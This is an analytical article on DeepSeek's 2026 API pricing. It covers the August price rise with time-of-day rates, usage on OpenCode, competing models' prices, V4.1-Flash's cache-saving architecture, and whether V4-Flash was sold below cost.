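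DeepSeek gave the details on 13 August, when it released the official V4-Pro. It also published DeepSeek Harness, the agent software it had used to test V4-Flash. *DeepSeek price increase lands with a Claude Code rival* (Constantin, 2026) describes Harness as a challenge to Anthropic's coding agent. DeepSeek (2026) announced the prices at the end of its release note, under the heading "API pricing update". It wrote that off-peak rates were 50% lower than peak rates and put a picture of a falling graph beside the sentence.

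The new rates took effect at midnight Beijing time on 17 August (16:00 UTC on 16 August). The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens and the cost of the standard agent session for each model. The old prices come from mranand, and the new ones from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

| | Old price | Off-peak | Peak | Increase off-peak | Increase at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, cache hit | $0.0028 | $0.007 | $0.014 | 150% | 400% |
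| V4-Flash, cache miss | $0.14 | $0.22 | $0.44 | 57% | 214% |
| V4-Flash, output | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 | 136% | 371% |
| V4-Flash, agent session | $0.12 | $0.24 | $0.49 | 95% | 289% |
| V4-Pro, cache hit | $0.003625 | $0.022 | $0.044 | 507% | 1,114% |
| V4-Pro, cache miss | $0.435 | $0.66 | $1.32 | 52% | 203% |
| V4-Pro, output | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 | 128% | 355% |
| V4-Pro, agent session | $0.34 | $0.74 | $1.47 | 117% | 335% |

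Off-peak prices were lower than the new peak prices, but all were at least 50% higher than the prices they replaced. An agent session on V4-Flash cost 24 cents off-peak, almost as much as it would have cost at peak hours under the plan DeepSeek announced in June.

DeepSeek had called V4-Pro's old price permanent on 22 May. It lasted 12 weeks after that.

The headline *DeepSeek launches V4 Pro at prices up to 14 times higher* (Sunil, 2026) compares V4-Pro's new peak price with V4-Flash's old price, which was due to end three days later. Under the new rates, V4-Pro costs three times as much as V4-Flash for all three kinds of token. The ratio for fresh input and output was about the same before the change.

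### Who paid how much more

Peak hours are 9am to noon and 2pm to 6pm in Beijing. Under the June plan they applied every day, and early accounts of the new rates did not specify the days. By 28 August, DeepSeek's documentation limited them to Monday to Friday, according to *The Token Price Became a Timetable* (paddo, 2026). This makes 35 of the week's 168 hours peak.

The increase depends on when a customer uses the model. These figures assume that use is spread evenly over the hours shown.

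| Customer of V4-Flash | Share of use at peak | Agent session | Multiple of old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office in New York, 9am to 5pm | 0% | $0.24 | 1.9 |
| Service running day and night, all week | 21% | $0.29 | 2.4 |
| Office in Copenhagen, 9am to 5pm | 38% | $0.33 | 2.7 |
| Office in Beijing, 9am to 6pm | 78% | $0.43 | 3.5 |

A company in Beijing could cut its bill nearly in half by running large jobs in the evening. That works for a batch of documents, but a programmer who needs an agent to fix a bug can't easily wait until 6pm.

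Haimaker, a company that sells access to many models through one connection, argues that the new prices affect coding agents most because agents rely heavily on cached input. That is true of V4-Pro, but hardly of V4-Flash. On V4-Flash, the off-peak cost of the agent session rose by 95%, compared with 96% for a chat with twice as much input as output and no cache hits. On V4-Pro, the agent session's cost rose by 117% and the chat's by 90%.

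This is because DeepSeek had charged only 1/120 of the fresh-input price for cached input on V4-Pro, and 1/50 on V4-Flash. Since August the fraction has been about 1/30 for both, still far below the usual one-tenth.

### A problem for flat-rate subscriptions

Companies that sold DeepSeek's models for a fixed monthly fee had to absorb the increase or pass it on. OpenCode Go cost $10 a month and had allowed up to $60 of usage. Within hours of DeepSeek's announcement, OpenCode cut the monthly limit to $30 for V4-Flash and $15 for V4-Pro, Haimaker reports.

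If OpenCode counted usage at DeepSeek's rates, a subscriber could originally run about 480 standard sessions a month on V4-Flash. The lower limit and the new off-peak price together cut that to about 124. Users complained on Reddit, where one of the most popular posts was titled "Bye bye OpenCode Go", and OpenCode restored the V4-Flash limit the next day. Subscribers could then run about 247 sessions a month, roughly half the original number.

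OpenCode's finances explain the haste. Its revenue was nearly $60 million a year, or about $164,000 a day. If V4-Flash had handled all 15 trillion tokens of daily traffic, with the same mix as the standard session, the daily bill would have been about $185,000 at DeepSeek's old prices and $360,000 at the new off-peak prices. OpenCode's revenue had probably grown since June, and it may have had better terms from other providers, but it could not have paid that much for long.

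Because V4-Flash's weights are open, OpenCode and Command Code could also look for other providers. mranand advises checking how a new provider handles long texts, caching and tool use, since a cheaper provider that cuts texts short or slows down under load can cost more in the end.

### Why DeepSeek raised its prices

DeepSeek said it was changing its prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", Rai reported. To move work out of busy hours, it could have kept the old price off-peak and doubled it at peak, as it had planned in June. Instead, it also raised off-peak prices, doubling the cost of an agent session at night and on weekends. That would help allocate resources only if computing capacity was scarce at those times too.

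Demand may have been high during Beijing's night, because OpenCode, Cline and Ollama have many users outside China and the American working day falls in those hours. Customers' requests at night may also compete with DeepSeek's own research and training.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek was short of computing capacity during the day. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI 向下沉，DeepSeek 往上走* describes frequent timeouts and delays at weekday peak hours and concludes that DeepSeek had too many users for its chips. It adds that very low prices had attracted many casual requests, which took up capacity that businesses needed. An OpenCode engineer cited by Haimaker also saw the price increase as a way to manage traffic rather than a sign of financial trouble.

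DeepSeek also had investors to consider. It raised about $7.4 billion in June, in its first round of outside funding, and in July it was planning another round at a valuation of about $74 billion, according to Reuters reports that Sunil summarises. The valuation under discussion in late May had been $44 billion. Rai reported that by August DeepSeek was preparing for a stock-market listing that could come before the end of the year.

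Higher prices would help with both. Investors often judge young companies by annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is a recent month's recurring revenue multiplied by twelve. A price rise in mid-August would therefore show up fully in September's ARR. Wallstreetcn argues that Chinese AI companies urgently needed to prove they could make money because funding was harder to find.

The increase could raise revenue even if many customers left. If the price is multiplied by *m*, revenue stays the same when use falls by this share:

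break-even fall in use = 1 − 1 / *m*

For a service running day and night, the agent session on V4-Flash costs 2.35 times as much as before, so if use fell by 57%, DeepSeek would earn the same revenue with less than half the computing work. That would appeal to a company short of chips and to one seeking investors, so the two motives are hard to tell apart.

The timing suggests that the shortage was the main reason for the price rise. DeepSeek was already looking for investors in May, yet it made V4-Pro's 75% discount permanent that month. It warned of higher prices in August, when demand was surging, six days after releasing the new model. The funding round and the listing may still have influenced how much it raised prices.

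### The fall in use

OpenCode's figures for the second half of August are patchy, but use of DeepSeek's models was well down by the end of the month. On Monday 31 August, 119,000 people used 4.8 trillion tokens on DeepSeek's models through OpenCode, according to OpenCode's *Model Data* (2026) and its companion page on DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's models accounted for all the 15 trillion tokens used in mid-August, their token use fell by about two-thirds in two weeks.

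The figure for Saturday 1 August is a safer starting point because it covers V4-Flash alone, which processed 8 trillion tokens that day. On Saturday 5 September, all of DeepSeek's models together processed 3.2 trillion, 60% less. The total reached its lowest point, 3.1 trillion, the next day.

Users left rather than cutting back. Between 31 August and the following Monday, the number of people using DeepSeek through OpenCode fell by about a fifth, and their total token use fell by about the same share. Those who stayed still averaged about 40 million tokens each a day, which is roughly four standard sessions. Four sessions cost 50 cents at the old price and 97 cents at the new off-peak price. Few professional programmers would give up a tool they liked over 47 cents a day, but hobbyists and people running many agents at once might.

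The price increase was only one possible cause of the fall. On 1 August, free trials had made up 5 trillion of the 8 trillion tokens, and developers had paid for the other 3 trillion. The total in early September was close to 3 trillion, so much of the fall may have come from the end of free use. OpenCode had also tightened its limits for a time, and other companies had released cheap models. On 10 September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 handled 5.9 trillion tokens on OpenCode, more than any single DeepSeek model.

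Developers still used 16 trillion tokens through OpenCode that day across all models, so many had probably changed models without changing tools. DeepSeek Harness also makes this easy, because users can replace almost every part of it, including the connection to DeepSeek's own API, and mranand soon added another provider to his copy.

Developers came back just as quickly after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September. Use of its models on OpenCode rose from 3.7 trillion tokens the day before the release to 12 trillion on 17 September. It then fell again, and on Friday 25 September it was 6.4 trillion, 42% lower than a week earlier. Over that week, use of models outside the platform's top nine more than doubled. By 26 October, use of DeepSeek's models had reached 21 trillion tokens.

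Swings of this size suggest that many developers choose whichever cheap model has the best offer that week, but DeepSeek's users were no less loyal than other companies'. In early November, 73% of V4.1-Flash's weekly users on OpenCode used it again the following week, compared with 65% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 64% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

OpenCode is also only one place where people use DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek reported about 92 trillion tokens a day on its official API as of 4 November, according to Amplifying, a website that tracks coding agents. V4.1-Flash had processed 27 trillion on OpenCode the day before. A company that uses DeepSeek's API directly has to test a new model and adapt its software before switching, so DeepSeek's total use probably fell less in August than its use on OpenCode did.

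## Rivals' cheap models and DeepSeek's new cut, August to December 2026

DeepSeek's price rise on 17 August created an opportunity for rivals with cheap models, and Google, Zhipu and Alibaba all made offers before the end of the month. On 10 September DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash and cut its prices. The standard agent session now cost 16 cents off-peak, down from 24 cents after the August increase but still more than the price of about 12 cents at the start of August.

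### Google, Zhipu and Alibaba in August

In mid-August Google temporarily halved the price of a new model in its Flash line, the faster and cheaper Gemini models. By 10 September it was offering both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 per million fresh input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until 31 December, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). That output price is half what Google had charged for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

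Even at half price, Google was not competing for DeepSeek's most price-sensitive customers. If Google charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input, the agent session costs $1.46 on either model, six times the off-peak cost of V4-Flash in late August. The discount matters more to companies that already use Google's models and were thinking of leaving. If the discount ends on schedule, the same session will cost them $2.93 from January.

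Zhipu first offered its model for free on OpenCode under the name Ox Alpha, without saying who had made it. Developers used 44 trillion tokens in six days. On 26 August Zhipu revealed that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash. An anonymous trial lets a company collect feedback from people who don't know whose model they are judging, and free tokens attract far more of them.

Ox Alpha averaged about 7.3 trillion tokens a day, nearly as many as V4-Flash handled on 1 August. At the new off-peak rates, 44 trillion tokens in the same mix as the standard session would have cost about $1.1 million on V4-Flash. Some developers who left DeepSeek in the second half of August probably went to Ox Alpha, since DeepSeek had just doubled their costs and Zhipu was charging nothing.

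Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the day that Zhipu revealed its model. Alibaba charged API users $0.16 for fresh input and $0.47 for output, nearly 30% less than V4-Flash's off-peak rates. For an agent, the comparison depends on the price of cached input. If Alibaba charged a tenth of the fresh-input price for it, the standard session would cost 28 cents, compared with 24 cents off-peak and 49 cents at peak on DeepSeek. A Chinese company whose programmers worked office hours could therefore save money by switching to Alibaba, but an American one probably could not.

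On 21 August, DeepSeek also filled a gap in its range by releasing V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, an experimental version of V4-Flash that accepts images, at the same rates as V4-Flash. According to its price page, the system converts each image into tokens based on the image's size and bills them as input.

### The new prices of 10 September

DeepSeek announced the price cut a day before it released the new model. The new rates took effect at noon Beijing time on 10 September, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek宣布下调Flash系列API价格，最高降幅60%* (2026) reported early on 9 September. The table compares them with the two earlier sets of prices, in dollars per million tokens.

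| | V4-Flash, 1 August | V4-Flash, from 17 August, off-peak | V4.1-Flash, off-peak | V4.1-Flash, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache hit | $0.0028 | $0.007 | $0.003 | $0.006 |
| Cache miss | $0.14 | $0.22 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Output | $0.28 | $0.66 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Agent session | $0.12 | $0.24 | $0.16 | $0.33 |

The session now cost 33% less than in late August but still 31% more than on 1 August. Output accounted for more than four-fifths of the remaining increase, because the prices of fresh and cached input had almost returned to their old level.

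The off-peak price of fresh input returned to 1 yuan per million tokens, its level before the increase. Cached input cost 0.02 yuan, again one-fiftieth of the fresh-input price, and output cost 4 yuan, twice its price before the increase. Foreign customers paid slightly more by comparison because DeepSeek converted 1 yuan to 14 cents in its July dollar prices and to 15 cents in September.

Press reports gave different figures for the size of the cut. The "60%" in the Chinese headline is the cut in the yuan price of cached input. The price of fresh input fell by a third and the price of output by 11%. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts estimated the reduction at up to 32%, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. That matches the cut in the dollar price of fresh input and happens to be close to the saving on the agent session. A developer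 who sends short questions and gets long answers saves about 10%.

The price still depended on the time of day. With the peak hours unchanged, a service running day and night paid about 20 cents per session, and an office in Beijing paid 29 cents. The office had paid 12 cents at the start of August and 43 cents after the increase, so its new price was still more than twice the original.

### A model that reads with half its layers

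DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. The technology blog zartbot (2026) suggested that V5 Flash would have been a better name. The model has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, and accepts images as well as text. It uses 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token.

The two figures differ because most of the input passes through only half the model. V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and DeepSeek calls the first 20 the encoder and the other 20 the decoder. The model needs all 40 to generate a token, because the last layer predicts the next one. Later tokens draw on earlier text only through its entries in the KV cache, so the model can skip any work on that text that isn't needed to produce those entries.

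In an ordinary model, each layer makes its cache entries from the output of the layer below, so every input token has to go through nearly all the layers. 量子位's *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了* explains that the decoder layers in V4.1-Flash make their entries for the long-range history directly from the output of layer 20. Most of the input can therefore stop at that layer. Only the most recent tokens have to continue through the decoder, because each decoder layer also keeps a detailed record of them. This cuts the computation needed to read a long input almost in half.

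At two arithmetic operations per active parameter, the two models compare as follows:

| Billions of operations per token | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 26 | 16 | −38% |
| Output | 26 | 32 | +23% |

The total falls by 28% for the standard session's fresh input and output. These figures exclude attention, which DeepSeek also made more efficient.

DeepSeek's prices changed in the same pattern. It cut the price of fresh input much more than the price of output, which now takes more arithmetic than before. This supports its statement that the lower prices came from a more efficient design, since a company that only wanted to win back developers would have had less reason to cut so unevenly. But DeepSeek could have kept the savings as profit, and losing users to Zhipu, Alibaba and Meta gave it a good reason to pass some of the savings on to customers.

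### Why a smaller cache makes cache hits cheaper

The split into encoder and decoder does not save any memory by itself. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) works this out for a simplified version of the design. Every layer still stores a key (used to find relevant text) and a value (the content that attention passes on) for every token:

cache size = 2 × layers × tokens × numbers per key or value × bytes per number

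None of these terms changes when the decoder makes its entries from the encoder's output, so DeepSeek had to shrink the cache by other means. It used two main methods.

First, groups of layers share their long-range history. One layer in each group creates the compressed entries and searches them for the parts relevant to the current token. Some of the other layers run their own search on the same entries, while the rest reuse both the entries and the search results. In the formula, fewer layers then store their own history. Second, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that DeepSeek stores the main part of the cache as 4-bit numbers. V4-Flash stored most of it at 8 bits.

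Together, these changes reduced the cache from about 3,600 bytes per token to 890. DeepSeek's first model, from 2023, needed about 390,000 bytes per token, 437 times as much as V4.1-Flash. For a coding agent with 142,000 tokens of text, the first model's cache would have taken up 55 gigabytes, compared with 0.51 for V4-Flash and 0.13 for V4.1-Flash.

A cache hit takes very little computation, so its cost comes mainly from storing the cache, moving it to the chips and holding it there. A smaller cache makes each step cheaper. Over a connection of 10 gigabytes per second, for example, loading the agent's 142,000 tokens onto the chips takes about 51 milliseconds with V4-Flash and 13 with V4.1-Flash. An agent that makes 43 requests may need to repeat this loading for each one.

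DeepSeek also reduced the disk space needed for each session's text to an eighth, so the same disks can hold eight times as many sessions or hold each one for longer. A programmer who returns from lunch is then more likely to find the text still stored and pay $0.003 per million tokens for it instead of $0.15.

DeepSeek cut the cache-hit price by 60% in yuan, less than these savings of 75% and 87.5%. If memory and storage make up most of the cost of a cache hit, DeepSeek kept part of the savings.

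The eight-chip server from the earlier example could hold 780 coding-agent users of V4-Flash. If DeepSeek stores V4.1-Flash's parameters as compactly as V4-Flash's, they take up about 304 gigabytes, up from 167. That leaves 263 of the server's 640 gigabytes for caches, enough for about 2,100 users.

This count leaves out another 196 billion parameters in Engram, a separate memory module where the model looks up stored information. If the provider keeps Engram in the chips' fast memory too, there is room for about 1,200 users, still over 50% more than with V4-Flash. DeepSeek had raised its prices in August when it was short of chips, so fitting more users on each server removed some of the reason for the increase.

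### How good the cheaper model was

In DeepSeek's own results, V4.1-Flash matched the best American models on some coding tests. It scored 74.2 on DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering test, compared with 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also beat Kimi K3 on every coding and agent test for which both had a score.

V4.1-Flash was much weaker than Opus 5 on difficult academic questions, scoring 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam to Opus 5's 56.3. On ProgramBench, the scores were 20.3 and 37.0. 量子位 found that V4.1-Flash beat DeepSeek's own V4-Pro on everything except breadth of knowledge.

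Developers therefore paid less for the same ability, even though V4.1-Flash cost more than the old V4-Flash. A session with a coding agent as good as V4-Pro cost 34 cents at the start of August, 74 cents off-peak after the price increase, and 16 cents with V4.1-Flash.

### V4-Pro stays on sale

DeepSeek first planned to withdraw V4-Pro. It announced on 10 September that, from noon Beijing time on 14 September, it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash and charge the lower Flash rates until V4.1-Pro was ready. The Next Web and Bloomberg reported V4-Pro's retirement based on this announcement.

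On 11 September DeepSeek said it would keep V4-Pro available after the 14th because users had asked for it, and that its price would not change, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). An off-peak session on V4-Pro still cost 74 cents, four and a half times as much as on V4.1-Flash.

Customers objected even though the new model was better and less than a quarter of the price. DeepSeek had given companies only a few days to test their products with it, and some may have needed V4-Pro's wider knowledge. After the reversal, companies could choose, and any that preferred V4.1-Flash could switch by changing the model's name in their code.

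DeepSeek retired V4-Flash from its own API on 10 September, six weeks after the model's official release, and temporarily redirected requests for it to V4.1-Flash. Other companies continued to sell access to V4-Flash because its weights were open.

### Tencent joins in and investors sell

Tencent has its own model, Hy3, but 第一财经 reported that the company added DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to its agent products WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy on the day of the release and offered a two-week discount. Tencent AI wrote that open source would always beat proprietary software.

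Tencent had also put about 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) into DeepSeek's first funding round, nearly a fifth of the total, which made it the largest outside investor. A popular DeepSeek model raises the value of that stake and brings users to Tencent's software, so Tencent can gain even if fewer developers choose Hy3.

Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax each fell by more than 8% in Hong Kong on 10 September, and Alibaba's fell by more than 2%, according to the Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. Zhipu and MiniMax depend on selling their own models, while Alibaba earns most of its money elsewhere.

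Investors had known about the price cut since before the Hong Kong market opened on 9 September. If the new prices had been their main worry, the shares should have fallen that day. The steep fall on the 10th suggests that the model's test results mattered as much, because they showed that DeepSeek could now offer a much more capable model at nearly its old price.

### List prices in September

Two of the companies whose shares fell were selling models that looked expensive beside V4.1-Flash. The table gives list prices on 10 September, mostly from Franzen, in dollars per million tokens. The price for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is its release price. The last column gives the cost of reading a million tokens of documents and writing 100,000 tokens of summaries, with no cache hits.

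| Model | Fresh input | Output | Document job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3, "Contributor" rate (Meta) | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.12 |
| V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | $0.16 | $0.47 | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.32 |
| V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.42 |
| MiniMax M3 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December (Google) | $0.75 | $3.75 | $1.13 |
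| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $1.84 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $4.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $4.00 | $20.00 | $6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $5.00 | $25.00 | $7.50 |

DeepSeek was no longer the cheapest for this job. Meta charged about half as much at its Contributor rate. The name suggests that customers also give Meta something other than money, most likely the right to use their data. Meta's normal price for the same model was $1.25 and $4.25, more than ten times the Contributor rate. Alibaba's new model cost the same as V4.1-Flash off-peak and half as much at peak hours. The Chinese delivery company Meituan also discounted its LongCat-2.0 by about 60%, to $0.30 and $1.20.

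For agents, however, V4.1-Flash is much cheaper because of its low price for cached input. Franzen describes an agent that rereads the same 500,000 tokens in each of 100 requests. That cached input alone costs $0.15 on V4.1-Flash off-peak, $15 on Kimi K3, $20 on Sol and $25 on Opus 5. The separate standard session costs a total of $5.85 on Kimi K3, $7.80 on Sol and $9.75 on Opus 5, which is 36 to 60 times as much as on V4.1-Flash off-peak.

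OpenAI left the price of Sol at $5 and $30 on 30 July but later lowered it, cutting the cost of the session by about a quarter from $10.25. Price competition had thus reached one of the leading American models, although Sol was still far too expensive to compete with DeepSeek on price.

Moonshot kept Kimi K3 at its July price. Zhipu charged the same for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2 and used its Flash model to compete at the cheap end. MiniMax was in a harder position because M3 cost the same as V4.1-Flash at peak hours and twice as much at all other times. M3 had also already lost to the older V4-Flash on both score and cost in Artificial Analysis's tests.

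Franzen also lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at $1 and $3. Those figures match Xiaomi's prices before its large cut in May, so they are probably out of date.

### Better models at the same price in October

On 17 October DeepSeek (2026) released an updated model, V4.1-Flash-1017, which it said scored higher, finished tasks faster and wrote shorter answers. If the update cut output by a fifth, for example, the off-peak session would cost 15 cents instead of 16.

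In the same announcement, DeepSeek opened its search engine to developers, charging $0.75 per 1,000 calls for their agents to search the web or fetch a page. Its API customers could make these calls for free through certain coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, until the end of October.

One call costs as much as 5,000 tokens of fresh input or 250,000 tokens of cached input. An agent that makes 20 calls in a session adds 1.5 cents to a bill of about 16 cents. For a research agent that makes 200, the calls would add 15 cents, nearly as much as the model itself costs. As tokens get cheaper, charges like this one make up a larger share of an agent's cost.

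V4.1-Pro was still missing from DeepSeek's list of releases in mid-November. DeepSeek had described V4.1-Flash as the smallest model in a new family and said the design would also work for larger ones, but had given no date or price for them.

### Prices that change from day to day

In November, the listed price of V4.1-Flash-1017 on OpenRouter changed every few days. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) reports the changes in dollars per million tokens.

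| Date | Fresh input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November | $0.02 | $0.108 |
| 17 November | $0.036 | $0.50 |
| 19 November | $0.035 | $0.15 |
| 20 November | $0.036 | $0.50 |
| 22 November | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| 24 November | $0.03 | $0.20 |
| 26 November | $0.15 | $0.60 |

Such changes probably appear when the listing switches between providers' offers, although the website attributes them to DeepSeek. OpenRouter passes requests to many providers, and V4.1-Flash's MIT licence allows any of them to sell the model. DeepSeek is unlikely to have cut its price by 80% on a Tuesday and restored it on the Thursday. The highest price in the table, $0.15 and $0.60, is DeepSeek's own off-peak rate. The listing returned to that rate on 26 November, which suggests that DeepSeek had not changed its price since September.

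The same error led to a December headline on overfeed.news, *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026), although DeepSeek had stopped selling V4-Flash in September. The article describes a price fall on 4 December that almost exactly reversed a rise the day before.

The lowest offer for V4.1-Flash-1017 was 87% below DeepSeek's off-peak price for fresh input and 82% below it for output. These low prices may have been promotions or come from providers with idle machines. The percentages also leave out cached input, which determines what an agent costs. At $0.02 for fresh input and $0.108 for output, with no discount for cached text, the standard session would cost 21 cents, more than DeepSeek charges off-peak.

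Small providers may find it hard to match DeepSeek on cached input, because they need storage as well as chips. In September DeepSeek invited companies planning an installation with 2,000 chips and a storage cluster to contact it. Few resellers operate on that scale. DeepSeek's advantage over them is therefore probably greatest for long agent sessions and smallest for short, unrelated requests.

### The American chip rule of 19 November

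A new American rule may push up Chinese companies' costs. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been able to rent abroad the Nvidia chips that they could not import.

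If they lose that access, they will have to compete for the chips already in China, and chip rents there will probably rise. A 50% increase in rent would make each token 50% more expensive to produce. DeepSeek could absorb some of the increase because V4.1-Flash fits more users on each server. Companies whose models have larger caches and more active parameters, such as Moonshot, could absorb less at their present prices.

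The rule should have much less effect on foreign customers who buy open models from resellers. An American provider can download V4.1-Flash and run it for American customers on its own chips. If the shortage in China gets worse, DeepSeek might have to raise its own prices while the same model stays cheap elsewhere.

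## Was V4-Flash sold below cost?

DeepSeek probably charged more for V4-Flash in July 2026 than it spent on the chips and electricity to run it. According to leaked figures, its API had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of the year, and other companies sold the same model for less. DeepSeek still lost money overall, because its revenue was far too small to cover its research and other overheads.

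### Two explanations for the July price

DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million uncached input tokens for V4-Flash and $0.28 per million output tokens. Either the model's design kept the cost of running it below those prices, or DeepSeek lost money on each request to gain users.

If V4-Flash was cheap to run, DeepSeek's API should have had a positive gross margin, and other companies should have been able to sell the model at a similar price for months. If DeepSeek was selling at a loss to gain users, its margin should have been negative, and it would probably have raised the price once it had enough of them. Other sellers should also have charged more, since they gain nothing from DeepSeek's growth.

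DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Flash in August, but a company short of chips would have done the same. Resale prices and margins are better evidence of whether the model was sold below cost.

### What other companies charged

V4-Flash's weights are open, so anyone may run it and sell access. The table compares DeepSeek's July price with those of Doubleword, which specialises in jobs that can wait, and SiliconFlow, which runs many open models for developers. It also includes the OpenRouter price for 26 November, as recorded by overfeed.news. Prices are in dollars per million tokens. The document job is reading a million tokens and writing 100,000, with no cache hits.

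| Seller | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Document job | Agent session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, July | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | $0.17 | $0.12 |
| Doubleword, immediate | $0.09 | $0.02 | $0.18 | $0.11 | $0.25 |
| Doubleword, delayed | $0.07 | $0.01 | $0.14 | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Doubleword, within 24 hours | $0.05 | $0.01 | $0.09 | $0.06 | $0.13 |
| SiliconFlow | $0.22 | $0.014 | $0.66 | $0.29 | $0.31 |
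| OpenRouter, 26 November | $0.06 | not listed | $0.18 | $0.08 | |

For the document job, Doubleword charged 36% less than DeepSeek had in July, and 65% less if the customer could wait a day. The November price on OpenRouter was 54% below DeepSeek's July price. If these sellers covered their costs, DeepSeek's July prices for fresh input and output were well above the cost of running the model.

For the agent session, however, Doubleword's cheapest service, which can take 24 hours, still cost slightly more than DeepSeek's immediate one. The OpenRouter seller would have had to charge less than about $0.008 for cached input to match DeepSeek. Resale prices therefore suggest that DeepSeek did not sell fresh input and output below cost, but they provide little evidence about its very low price for cached input.

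### How far to trust resale prices

Some low prices are introductory offers. overfeed.news counted 42 changes in V4-Flash's OpenRouter price in the 91 days to 26 November. The input price fell as low as $0.0051 on 3 October, less than 4% of DeepSeek's July price, and reached $0.44 on 20 October. Doubleword's standing price list is better evidence of what the model costs to run than the October low, which is not a reliable guide.

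Slower service is also cheaper to provide. Doubleword warns that its immediate service has limited availability, and a seller whose customers can wait can run their requests when its machines are less busy. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* puts the cost of running V4-Pro on identical chips at $0.009 per million tokens if each user receives 50 tokens per second, and at $0.14 if each receives 200.

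Resellers may also be selling at a loss to attract customers, as DeepSeek could, and covering the loss with investors' money. But this is a poor long-term plan, because a reseller's customers can switch to another seller by changing a few lines of code.

Finally, resellers outside China can use better chips. Umans, a small company that sells access to open models, began offering V4-Flash for $0.14 per million input tokens on 3 August. *DeepSeek V4 Flash: when model, silicon and serving align*, its paper on the service, credits the low price partly to a generation of chips that DeepSeek cannot get. A full node, or group of chips, processed 95,000 tokens per second. That is 342 million an hour, which would earn about $48 if they were all uncached input. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $34 an hour to rent at the retail rate SemiAnalysis uses. A node that handled mostly cached text would earn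 far less, so the throughput figure alone doesn't prove that Umans made a profit.

High resale prices are not conclusive either. SiliconFlow's prices for fresh input and output exactly match DeepSeek's off-peak rates from 17 August, so it probably copied them instead of basing its prices on its own costs.

Low traffic makes it much harder to compete with DeepSeek. Spheron's *DeepSeek API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs* (2026) calculates that a company would need to process hundreds of millions of tokens a day, sometimes billions, before running its own model became cheaper than paying DeepSeek's July prices. For two leading American models, the figure was between 16 million and 108 million. Spheron sells GPU capacity, so a lower figure would have helped its business. A small company could easily lose money at a price that was profitable for DeepSeek.

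### DeepSeek's 2025 estimate

In early 2025, DeepSeek published its first figures on the profitability of running its models, reporting a theoretical profit of 545% over one day. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) stressed that this profit was theoretical. DeepSeek had calculated its revenue as if every user paid the price of R1, its more expensive model, although many paid the lower price of V3 or nothing at all.

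The theoretical revenue was about $205 million a year, but The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* implies that DeepSeek earned only about $7 million in all of 2025. The servers in the 2025 estimate would have cost about $32 million a year.

This comparison is rough because DeepSeek measured only a single day, soon after R1 had made it famous. But the service as a whole very probably lost money in 2025, mainly because most people used it for free. DeepSeek could still have made a profit on each request from a paying developer.

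### The leaked figures for 2026

The Information's figures come from two people with knowledge of DeepSeek's finances and cover January to July 2026, before the August price rise.

| | 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 48 million yuan | 475 million yuan |
| Net loss | 935 million yuan | 715 million yuan |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 1.2 billion yuan | 11 billion yuan |
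| Gross margin, whole company | | 44.6% |
| Gross margin, API | | 82.9% |

The Standard's *DeepSeeks first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan* gives the revenue, losses and margins. 凤凰网's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) adds infrastructure spending, which includes both rented servers and purchased chips.

An API margin of 82.9% means DeepSeek spent about 17 cents to earn each dollar of API revenue. If V4-Flash had the same margin as the rest of the API, the standard agent session cost DeepSeek about 2 cents to run, and the customer paid 12.5 cents.

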